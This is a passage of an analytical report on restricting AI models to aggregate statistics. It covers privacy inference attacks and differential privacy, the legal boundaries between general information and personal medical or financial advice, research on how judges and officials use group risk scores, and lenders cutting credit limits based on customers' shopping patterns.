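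Differential privacy weakened the warfarin attack but made the dosing formulas less safe. With an ε of 1, the attacker did only about five points better than guessing the most common combination. In simulated clinical trials, patients dosed by the noisy formulas with an ε of 5 or less had a higher risk of death, up to 1.26 times the risk under the standard practice of giving everyone the same starting dose. The attack and the dosing formula both rely on the link between gene and dose, so noise strong enough to hide that link also made the formula dangerous. A second method, which released a noisy version of the dataset, let the attacker beat the baseline on VKORC1 at every ε tested.

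### Withholding one's own record

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, studied more generally how much a model helps someone guess a sensitive fact. Imputation is the ordinary statistical practice of filling in a missing value from other people's data. In one test, the attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients using a model trained on Texas hospital records. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had:

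| Records the attacker already has | Imputation without the model | Can query the model | Can see inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model was little help to an attacker who already had plenty of data. With only 50 records, an attacker who could inspect the model's internals was right about twice as often as one who relied on imputation. The attacker mostly learned from the model which traits go together in the population. A lender with years of loan records would probably gain less from another bank's aggregates than a new lender with none.

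The team then removed the most vulnerable patients from the training data, about 39 in each run, and retrained the model. About 23 of the removed patients were still vulnerable, and about 11 other patients became vulnerable. Training with differential privacy at an ε of 1 did not help either. In a second dataset, from the US census, the attacker looked for Asian respondents and started with 5,000 records. The attacker who could see inside the model was right on 85% of the 100 most confident guesses without differential privacy and 88% with it. The model trained with differential privacy was 86% accurate at its intended task.

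In the warfarin study, by contrast, an ε of 1 largely stopped the attack, but the noise also ruined the model. In the census test, both the model and the pattern the attacker relied on remained useful. Someone worried about such a pattern cannot escape it by keeping their own record out of the data.

### Whether such an inference violates privacy

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. The smoking study fails this strict standard, and so does almost any useful statistic. In Dwork's well-known example, an attacker knows only that a certain radio presenter is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average lets the attacker work out the presenter's height, whether or not she is in the data.

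Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's standard with a guarantee only that a person should be almost indifferent to whether an analysis includes their data, as *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains. The analysis may still harm a smoker whether or not it includes their data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) turns this guarantee into a causal test, under which an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's information caused it. The Census Bureau's team applied a similar test to its own attack.

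Many defenders of differential privacy think this is the right place to draw the line. Bun and colleagues, who include three of its four inventors, argue that if predicting a smoker's cancer risk violated his privacy, then science itself would be an attack on privacy. Frank McSherry, the fourth inventor, responded to research on inference attacks in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, which Jayaraman and Evans cite for the view that statistical inference is just science and doesn't threaten privacy. McSherry also distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you". In the warfarin case, a patient's recorded genotype would be their secret, while a guess at it based on their dose and other patients' records would be a secret about them.

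Bun and colleagues also argue that a prediction of ethnicity from surname and address is not about the individual, since it changes if the person moves across the country. This argument is less convincing, because an applicant denied a loan over her district and age is still harmed personally, and moving house to improve a score is rarely practical.

The EDPB reaches a similar result in law through its draft guidelines, which include a "No Inference" test for deciding whether a dataset is anonymous. A dataset passes if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from it. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the dataset, and go beyond what general knowledge or data about the population would reveal.

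If an auditor can't trace how an inference about a person was made, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without that person's record. If the inference works equally well, it didn't rely on the record. The officer's 31% would probably pass this test. The applicant was never in the data, so removing her changes nothing. Even if she had been one of the 42 borrowers, leaving her out would change the rate only to 29% or 32%, depending on whether she had defaulted. It is less clear that 42 people count as "the population at large", which the guidelines describe as a large group whose traits are extrapolated from a sample.

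The EDPB's example of a bank using old records to judge a new loan applicant is classified the same way, because the inference comes from a general pattern. The test identifies where the information came from and was never meant to measure how badly the decision affects the applicant.

Critics accept that differential privacy provides the guarantee it claims, but think the guarantee leaves out something important. *Inferential or Differential* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes differential privacy from "inferential privacy", which concerns what someone can infer about a person from other people's records. The paper also questions the practical relevance of the proof that Dalenius's standard is impossible, because the proof models the attacker as a computer program and a human attacker may behave differently.

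In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010), the computer scientist Graham Cormode used data released under differential privacy to build a model that predicts private facts about individuals. The model was about as accurate for people outside the data as for people in it. Cormode notes that this is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, since the model depends very little on any one record. But the inferences would not have been possible without the release, so they are disclosures in Dalenius's sense.

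The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff names this concern in *Predictive privacy* (2021). He argues that predicting sensitive information about a person from many other people's data violates their predictive privacy if it is done without their knowledge or against their will and leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. The prediction need not be correct. The definition would cover the applicant if the officer secretly treated her as a likely defaulter because 31% of a group had defaulted, even though most had not.

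Mühlhoff also argues that consent works badly here, because data from people who agree to share it can be used to predict things about those who refuse. This matches the experiments in which removing a patient's record often left the patient just as exposed. Bun and colleagues' objection still applies, since a ban on all such predictions would rule out much of medicine. Mühlhoff's definition avoids part of that problem by covering only sensitive predictions that people have not agreed to and that lead to consequential decisions.

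The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the inference a privacy breach. Both accept that a study can change how an insurer treats someone who never took part, and that protecting individual records does not prevent this. The label matters when a regulator has to decide whether a dataset is anonymous, but much less for an aggregate-only restriction. Such a restriction is supposed to prevent harm of any kind, and an applicant who loses a loan because of the inference is harmed whether or not it counts as a breach of her privacy.

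Data protection law covers a conclusion about a person even when the data behind it is anonymous. In an example from the European Data Protection Board, "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but if someone infers from it that "Connor likes green", that statement is personal data. Likewise, the default rate of 42 borrowers may be anonymous, but if a bank officer relies on it to write "high risk" in an applicant's file, the note is personal data and the bank must handle it under data protection law. The restriction on the model does not apply to the note, because the officer wrote it.

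## Where general information ends and an individual prescription begins

The restriction applies to the model but not to the loan officer, so the model must not write "high risk" in an applicant's file or recommend a refusal. To enforce this, designers need a test for when an answer becomes advice about one person. Medical and financial regulators already use such tests, and none of them depends only on whether the answer mentions an individual.

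### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A 2016 law exempts some of this software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
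2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA does not require the output to be general. Exempt software can read a woman's family history, past mammograms and genetic test result, then recommend that her doctor consider screening her more often. An aggregate-only restriction would forbid that output. The FDA cares more about who reads the advice, and whether they have the time and information to question it. The table pairs similar examples from the guidance, all of which concern one patient:

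| Outside the FDA's active oversight | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems for a doctor to consider | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor full reports of the studies used | Ranks depression treatments without the full reports |
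| Lists next steps for a doctor treating a patient with pre-diabetes | Calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient to take |

The FDA treats urgent cases differently because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. The bias gets worse when a doctor has no time to consider anything else.

The FDA used to require exempt software to offer several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that this forced developers to add artificial alternatives where guidelines recommended a single best option. Since January 2026, the FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance gives examples, such as software that names one antibiotic, but no general method for deciding when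 only one option is appropriate.

Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device no matter how well it explains them, though under separate policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products. The same recommendation can therefore be exempt in software for doctors but regulated in software for patients.

### A newsletter and a telephone hotline

US investment law distinguishes publishing from personal service. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, people who are paid to advise others about securities must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" financial publication of general and regular circulation.

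Christopher Lowe tested that exclusion. After he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money, the SEC revoked his company's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters that told subscribers which stocks to buy, sell or hold. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), five of the eight justices who took part held that the newsletters fell outside the Act because Lowe did not tailor their advice to any one subscriber's holdings or needs. The other three thought Lowe was an investment adviser under the Act, but that the constitutional right to free speech protected his newsletters.

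Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. A lower court had barred him from giving them information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personal advice. He could therefore recommend buying gold in print to thousands of readers, but not to one of them by telephone.

The majority reasoned that personal dealings create dangers of fraud and overreaching that don't arise when a publication is sold on the open market. By that reasoning, a chatbot's answer seems closer to the hotline than to the newsletter, even if it contains only general facts. The chatbot writes it on request for one person, and usually nobody else sees it.

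### Advice that would suit almost anyone

Under Australian law, financial product advice is "personal" if the provider has considered at least one of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other financial product advice is "general". A firm that gives personal advice must act in the client's best interests and provide a written statement of the advice.

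Two subsidiaries of the bank Westpac, which were licensed to give only general advice, phoned customers to encourage them to move their other pension savings into a Westpac account. The calls began with a warning that the discussion was general and would not consider the customer's personal financial needs. The caller then asked what the customer hoped to gain. When one customer mentioned lower fees and easier management, the caller replied that these were the two main reasons other clients combined their accounts, and offered to arrange the transfer during the call.

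Westpac argued that such aims were too generic to make the advice personal. In *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), all five judges of the High Court of Australia ruled against the bank. Four of them held in a joint judgment that an objective can be personal even if most people share it, and that advice does not stop being personal because it would suit most people. The opening warning did not make the advice general, because the caller immediately asked about the customer's own aims.

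Even judges disagreed about whether the calls contained personal advice. The Federal Court of Australia (2018) found that they did not, but an appeal court reversed that finding in 2019. The regulator, ASIC (2021), had started the case in December 2016, so it took more than four years to settle the status of calls to 14 customers. The High Court's decision concerned the calls, not the letters Westpac had sent beforehand. One type of letter also promoted combining accounts, but recommended that customers with a financial adviser ask that adviser for personal advice.

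The ruling matters for an AI system that asks about a user's goals and then replies with what "people like you" usually do. The reply describes a group, but an Australian court could well treat it as personal financial advice. A disclaimer at the start of the conversation would be a weak defence.

### Recommendations designed for groups

The UK has created a category between general information and full individual advice, called "targeted support". It allows authorised firms to give customers ready-made suggestions about pensions and investments. *PS25/22* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a planned start date of 6 April 2026. The firm defines a segment of consumers who share a need and, where relevant, certain characteristics. It then chooses a suggestion for the segment and offers it to customers who match.

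The FCA's *Targeted support* (2026) requires a segment to be detailed enough for the firm to judge whether the suggestion would suit an individual in it, but not so detailed that an investment adviser would see it as a comprehensive look at someone's circumstances.

For example, a firm could suggest a monthly payment into an investment fund to people who hold more cash than they need for emergencies. It could also suggest that someone buy an annuity, a product that turns pension savings into a regular income, and describe useful features. It could not recommend a particular annuity or give a quotation. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) explains that either would take more personalisation than a model based on groups allows.

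Targeted support resembles an aggregate-only system because the firm designs its advice for a group, but the output is still an individual prescription. The FCA calls the recommendations "personal to the consumer", and they cover support that it would otherwise regulate as a personal recommendation. A firm must also withhold a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, something about the customer that indicates the suggestion may be unsuitable.

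Firms found the limits hard to apply. Of the 70 respondents to a question about case studies, 60 wanted examples of what "sufficiently granular" means, and the FCA accepts that firms will interpret the requirement differently. Eight respondents to another question pointed out a tension between segments and AI, which allows a high degree of personalisation. The FCA replied that its rules focus on outcomes and should remain suitable as technology develops. That may be optimistic, because a model given 40 facts about a customer can narrow a segment until it fits her closely, much as the loan officer did with five questions about default rates.

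### Rules written for AI services

OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed and that it would keep helping people understand legal and health information. The policy limits how customers may use the service, so it is not evidence that the model can separate tailored advice from information.

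An Illinois law of August 2025 goes further for psychotherapy. It bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The law exempts self-help and educational materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. It therefore combines professional review, as in the FDA's exemption, with freedom to publish, as in Lowe's case. A chatbot that writes "self-help material" for one distressed user who has just described their week is harder to classify.

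### One question in four wordings

Suppose a woman of 62 types her cholesterol and blood pressure results into a chatbot that has an aggregate-only restriction. Suppose also that a guideline recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people of her age with these results, but that only 40% of them take one. She could ask for help in four ways:

| Her question | A direct answer | Allowed by the wording of the restriction? |
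|---|---|---|
| What should I take? | "You should take a statin." | No |
| What do people like me take? | "About 40% take a statin. Most take nothing." | Yes |
| What does the guideline say for a 62-year-old with these results? | "It recommends a statin." | Yes |
| Write a leaflet for such patients. | "If you are 62 and have these results, guidelines recommend a statin." | Yes |

If a patient asks what similar people take, the answer describes what patients do rather than what doctors recommend, and it could persuade her that she needs no treatment. In this case, an aggregate-only restriction would allow the answer most likely to mislead her and forbid the clearest one.

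When she asks about the guideline, the chatbot states a rule for a class of patients, and she takes the last step herself by concluding that the rule applies to her. A doctor uses judgement in taking this step, because the doctor may know of a reason to make an exception. The patient chose the class by typing in her own details, so for her the step is almost automatic. If x stands for her details and g(x) for the treatment that the guideline recommends for them, she learns nearly as much from "the guideline recommends g(x) for people with x" as from "take g(x)".

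A leaflet can list side effects and the people who should not take the drug. A clinic could give the same leaflet to hundreds of patients, which would make it more like Lowe's newsletter. But if a patient asked for the leaflet herself, she may be its only reader.

In all three permitted versions, the chatbot uses the same personal details to answer the same woman, and in the last two it also points her to the same drug. A filter that checks only for "you should" would miss this. Checking her question too would help, but the filter still couldn't determine whether someone asking for a leaflet is a patient or works for a clinic.

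A developer could try a stricter test that counts an answer as general only if it would stay the same whatever the user had typed about herself. An auditor could check this by changing the details and comparing the answers. A leaflet that covers every age and result would pass, while all four answers in the table would fail. But the test would stop a clinic employee from getting a leaflet for 62-year-olds, and it would miss calls like Westpac's, where the callers gave different customers much the same recommendation.

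The stricter test could also make the chatbot less safe. Suppose the woman mentions that she is taking clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous side effects when combined with simvastatin, a common statin. The ordinary restriction stops the chatbot from telling her "don't take simvastatin", but allows it to warn that "people taking clarithromycin should not take simvastatin", which would protect her about as well. Under the stricter test, the chatbot could not add that warning in response to what she said. The FCA's rule is safer here because it requires firms to act on what they know about a customer.

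The loan officer can likewise replace "Should I refuse this applicant?" with "What does our lending policy say about self-employed applicants under 30 who have never borrowed from us?" If the policy is to refuse them, the model can recommend a refusal without mentioning the applicant.

### The cost of withholding advice

The best figures on what people lose come from British finance. The FCA estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people. Only 9% of adults received regulated advice on investments, pension saving or retirement planning in the year to May 2024. Many people cannot afford full advice, and firms are wary of offering more specific help in case it crosses the legal boundary. People then turn to other sources. Among investors aged 18 to 34, 45% had used social media to research investments.

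These figures show how many people go without advice, but not how much money they lose or how much of the gap the legal boundary causes. The FCA estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade, but this estimate doesn't cover how much the support would help them. The FCA plans to review take-up within two years of March 2026, when applications were due to open, and may later examine whether customers are better off.

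The Westpac case, however, shows why people need protection from bad advice. The bank's callers did not mention that moving savings could trigger fee penalties or cause customers to lose their insurance. Money Management's *Westpac to pay $10.5m penalty for personal advice case* reports that the campaign brought almost A$650 million into Westpac's funds between 2013 and 2016, and that the bank later paid a A$10.5 million penalty over the 14 customers. The A$650 million measures Westpac's gain and doesn't show how many customers ended up worse off.

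Australian law allowed advisers to give those customers personal advice if they had the right licence, put the customer's interests first and explained the advice in writing. The FDA similarly allows companies to sell an insulin calculator if they meet the rules for devices. An aggregate-only restriction does not allow individual advice under any conditions, so mistaking general information for personal advice has worse consequences. The user gets no answer, rather than the provider having extra duties to meet as it would if a regulator made the same mistake. This matters most to people who have no doctor or adviser to ask.

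## How people use group statistics when they judge one person

An AI system restricted to group figures leaves its users to decide what those figures mean for one person. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people often ignore such figures, or believe them and still refuse to act on them. A loan officer who ignored a 31% default rate among similar borrowers would treat the applicant no differently, and the restriction would protect the applicant well. But judges have also relied on group data to decide what happens to one person, even when the file included a written warning.

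### Engineers and lawyers

In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers (*On the Psychology of Prediction*, 1973). They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

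The share of engineers in the pool is a base rate, meaning how common something is in a group. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are the odds in the pool multiplied by how much better his description fits engineers than lawyers. Both groups read the same description, so the second group's odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times as high. If the first group put the probability at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%. Their average answers across the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

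The participants used the base rate when they knew nothing else about a man, but disregarded it when they read a description that revealed nothing about his job. With no description, they answered 30% or 70%, depending on the pool. When they read that "Dick" was 30, married, able and well liked, both groups answered 50%.

Ignoring a base rate can hurt the person being judged. Suppose 9% of a district's borrowers default, and untidy application forms are twice as common among defaulters as among other borrowers. An applicant with an untidy form has about a 17% chance of defaulting. An officer who forgets the 9% and thinks only about the form might put the chance at 67%. Taking the aggregate default rate into account would protect the applicant from this snap judgement.

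Later work showed that the neglect depends on how people encounter the figures. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the engineer-lawyer problem and had some participants draw the descriptions at random themselves. Those participants' estimates came closer to Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that restating similar problems as counts of people, rather than percentages, raised the share of correct reasoning from 16% to 46%. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the long dispute that followed and sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but not with his wish to discredit the original findings. For the bank, the 1995 result suggests that "13 of 42 borrowers" may influence an officer more than "31%".

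### The blue bus and the proof paradox

People can also accept a group figure and still decline to act on it. In experiments published by the psychologist Gary Wells in 1992, participants judged a case in which a woman sues the Blue Bus Company after a bus kills her dog. Some learned that the company ran 80% of the buses on that road. Others learned that a witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time had reported a blue one. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) reports that both groups thought the company was about equally likely to be responsible, but those who learned of the witness were more willing to find against it. The paper suggests that jurors are reluctant to find against a defendant when they can easily imagine an alternative, in this case that the other company's bus killed the dog.

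Courts often behave the same way. In most civil cases a claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and 80% is well above that. Yet in 1945 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let a jury hold a bus company liable when the main evidence was that no other company had a licence to run buses on the street. Philosophers and lawyers call this conflict the proof paradox.

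Courts would be right more often if they blamed Blue Bus whenever there was no witness. Suppose buses kill 100 dogs with no witnesses. A court that always blamed Blue Bus would be right 80 times, while one that never did would be right 20 times. But always blaming Blue Bus would make it pay for the 20 accidents its rival caused, while the rival paid nothing. Neither company could then save much in damages by driving more carefully.

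In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher developed another defence of the courts, based on whether the evidence depends on what happened. If a rival's bus had hit the dog, the witness would probably have reported a different colour, but Blue Bus would still run 80% of the buses. The argument has some force, but the witness's reliability is also a statistic about past reports, and courts accept DNA matches whose weight depends on how rare a profile is in the population.

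Resistance to judging one person by group statistics has limits in law too. *Differential Etiology* explains that someone who blames an illness on a toxic exposure must prove both that the exposure can cause the illness and that it caused theirs. Studies of groups can show only the first, so an expert usually testifies about the patient. Some US courts nevertheless accept group data for both if the exposure more than doubles the rate of the illness, because the exposure would then have caused most cases among exposed people.

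### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a defendant's history with data on other offenders. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* gives the text of the state Supreme Court's 2016 decision on whether the judge could use those scores.

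Loomis argued that he had a right to an individual sentence but had received one based on group data. The developer's guide supported part of his case, since it described risk assessment as predicting how groups behave. The state corrections department also acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest could score medium or high for risk of violence without having committed a violent offence.

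The court allowed judges to use the scores, with limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as decisive on whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors support the sentence, and must receive a written caution that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and "not a particular high-risk individual".

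Loomis's case gives some reason to doubt that a caution is enough. His report already included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The sentencing judge still told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge also cited the risk tools, along with Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, when ruling out probation. He later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may be true, but the statement also shows how easily a judge can meet the duty to name other factors.

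Kahneman and Tversky ran a more controlled test of a warning, though not on judges. They asked students to predict what people were studying from brief personality sketches. They told one group that such predictions were right about 55% of the time and another group about 27%. Students given the lower figure had an average confidence of 56% in their first choice, compared with 70% in the other group, but their rankings of the possible subjects were not significantly closer to the base rates. A sentencing judge might likewise read the caution, feel less sure about the score and still impose the same sentence.

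### What judges do with risk scores

Field studies show how much such numbers change real decisions. Most are about bail, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return or to demand money first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use, takes each person's age and criminal history and rates their risk of missing court or being arrested again. Local officials then turn the ratings into a recommendation. An aggregate-only restriction would forbid both the rating and the recommendation, so these studies test a stronger influence than a group rate alone.

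In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff gave the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to the judge only when a case number ended in an even digit, which in effect made it a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions in the first 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that in these cases the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when given the PSA, but did not make more accurate decisions.

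*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The table combines figures from both trials, including the final Dane County results from *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

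| Cases | Judge's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, interim data | Agrees with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Dane County, rated 5 out of 6 for new crime | Release without cash bail | 58% | 45% |
| Utah, all cases | Agrees with the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Utah, PSA recommends release | Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, PSA does not recommend release | Release without cash bail | 15% | 16% |

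In Dane County, seeing the printout led judges to make 13 more out of every 100 people with a high rating pay for release. In Utah, the PSA mainly helped people whom it rated as safe to release. But most decisions stayed the same in both places, and Utah judges still demanded bail from most of the people the PSA would have released.

The changes in Dane County brought no measurable benefit, as arrests for new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly between the two halves of the trial. Danser and colleagues suspect that the ratings distinguished poorly between people and that bail deterred almost nobody. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay a small amount.

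A judge needs more than that estimate to decide what to do. A group's rearrest rate shows how often people like the defendant are rearrested after release, but not whether bail would prevent rearrests. The Utah team argues that a high score therefore shouldn't count as advice to intervene. An aggregate-only system that reported rearrest rates would also leave out whether bail works, and a judge could assume that people in high-risk groups need tougher treatment.

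A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and the judges drifted back towards their old habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that in Virginia felony sentencing, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, with no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges there were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, because they saw youth as a mitigating factor.

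Judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from officials' release recommendations in as many as 66% of cases, according to a federal court finding cited in Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Judges also have their own standing to protect, since a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who relied on it (*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 2025).

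### Experts who may speak only about groups

Courts provide the closest human precedent for an aggregate-only rule. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes "framework" evidence, which describes general research, from "diagnostic" evidence, which applies that research to the case. Many US courts limit experts on eyewitness memory to framework evidence. The expert may tell jurors that people identify strangers of another race less accurately than strangers of their own, but not that the witness in this trial picked the wrong man.

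The limit exists because research shows which conditions make mistakes more common but gives no valid way to tell whether one identification is mistaken. Experts also rarely find out whether their guesses were right. Faigman and colleagues would allow diagnostic evidence where a field has sound methods for individual cases, as medicine often does, but an aggregate-only restriction makes no exception for such fields.

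Courts apply the limit inconsistently and seldom explain why. A North Carolina court upheld the exclusion of an expert partly because the expert had not interviewed the witnesses, and Texas's highest criminal court has wanted experts to fit their research as closely as possible to the case. An expert who spoke only about groups would satisfy some judges but not others.

Lawyers can also get around it with a hypothetical question that repeats every detail of the case except the person's name. Faigman and colleagues treat the answer as diagnostic, and it makes sense to treat a chatbot's answer about "a 62-year-old with these results" the same way. They suggest letting the expert say that certain facts make an outcome more likely, but not that the outcome is likely for the person described, unless research supports that claim. The bank's model could follow this rule by reporting that tenants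 default more often than homeowners, without giving a default rate for a group that matches the applicant.

After the expert describes the group findings, the jurors apply them to the individual case. Faigman and colleagues expect jurors to manage this with eyewitness research, but accept that jurors may struggle with studies of what causes disease. They also see a risk that jurors will overcorrect and distrust every eyewitness. The social psychologists Susan Fiske and Eugene Borgida object to this division of labour. They think a qualified scientist can offer an informed opinion about one case, as long as it is expressed as a probability.

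Borgida had earlier evidence that jurors need the help. In a mock rape trial study that he and Nancy Brekke published in 1988, general testimony about rape influenced jurors less than testimony that also included a hypothetical example resembling the case. This fits the engineer-lawyer results, in which people stopped using a group figure once they had a person to think about. An expert who can discuss only general research may therefore barely change jurors' views.

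A court offers protections that the bank's applicant lacks. Jurors hear both sides, a judge instructs them, and the opposing lawyer can challenge the expert in front of them. A loan officer reads the default rate with no one there to challenge it, and the applicant may never learn that it existed.

### When people are likely to take the step

People seem most likely to apply a group figure to one person when they have little else to go on. Kahneman and Tversky's participants used the base rate in full only when they had no description of the person. But having less evidence doesn't always make people rely more on the group figure. Utah's judges worked from paper files, yet the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations by about as much as in Dane County, where the judge held a hearing and could hear from lawyers. A paper file still contains a police officer's account of the arrest,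 and Kahneman and Tversky's participants set aside the base rate even when given an uninformative description of a man named Dick.

Group statistics are also more attractive to those who make many decisions. A juror decides one case and may feel that an 80% probability is too uncertain to justify blaming anyone. Lenders and insurers decide thousands of applications and gain or lose by the average result, so they have built their businesses on figures that can be profitable even when they are wrong about many individuals.

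A target gives the person making the decision the same incentive as the institution. If a bank tells its loan officers to keep defaults below 5%, an officer takes a personal risk by approving an applicant from a group with a 31% default rate. If the officer refuses her, he will never find out whether she would have repaid. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had to consult the risk assessment but could still set bail as they saw fit, and its influence faded.

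None of these studies tested the three conditions together, and the bail trials included no officials with a numerical target. But all three would apply to a loan officer who has to get through 40 applications in a day, has a limit on defaults and is assessing someone who has never borrowed. That officer is much more likely than a juror to treat the group's 31% as the applicant's own risk.

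## Credit: group statistics in decisions about borrowers

Lenders have used group figures to make decisions about individual customers for decades, but they rarely tell the customer as plainly as American Express did in October 2008. The company cut the credit limit of Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, from $10,800 to $3,800. It wrote, "Other customers who have used their card at establishments where you recently shopped have ..."

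Johnson had a credit score of 764 out of 850 and said he had never paid late, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009). In its letter, American Express also cited his debt level, repayment history and length of credit history, but he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that none of these justified the cut. The company would not tell him which shops had counted against him. The only unusual purchase he could find was at a Wal-Mart near his home, where he had never used the card before.

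An aggregate-only system could have supplied the reason in that letter, because "customers of these shops repay poorly" is a statement about a group. Johnson learned the reason only because US rules require lenders to tell customers the main reasons for such a cut.

Two days after ABC broadcast Johnson's story, American Express announced that it had stopped using "shopping patterns", which it called a "contributing factor" in some credit limit cuts (Cuomo and Shaylor, 2009, *'GMA' Gets Answers*). A spokeswoman told The New York Times, in *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009), that the letters wrongly implied that the company looked at specific merchants. The company had also considered house prices in customers' areas and which lender held their mortgage. It never restored Johnson's limit.

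The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits* has the best figures on how common this was. It surveyed 175 card issuers without naming them. Six had used details of customers' purchases or the identity of their mortgage lender to cut limits. About 324,000 cardholders had their limits cut at least partly for these reasons between November 2007 and November 2009, including 90,388 because of where they had shopped. One issuer had checked the repayment records of similar customers who shopped at the same merchants, which closely matches Johnson's letter.

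These cuts were a small share of the total. In November 2009, the two issuers still using such information reduced about 340,000 limits, fewer than 1,900 of them partly because of that information. But the survey counted only customers whose notices listed the practice among up to four main reasons, so it missed anyone for whom the practice was a minor factor.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008) alleged that CompuCredit, which marketed cards to people with poor credit, cut customers' credit limits because they had used their cards at places such as marriage counsellors, tyre repair shops, bars and pawnshops. In some cases it allegedly cut the limit below what the customer already owed, then charged a fee for exceeding it.

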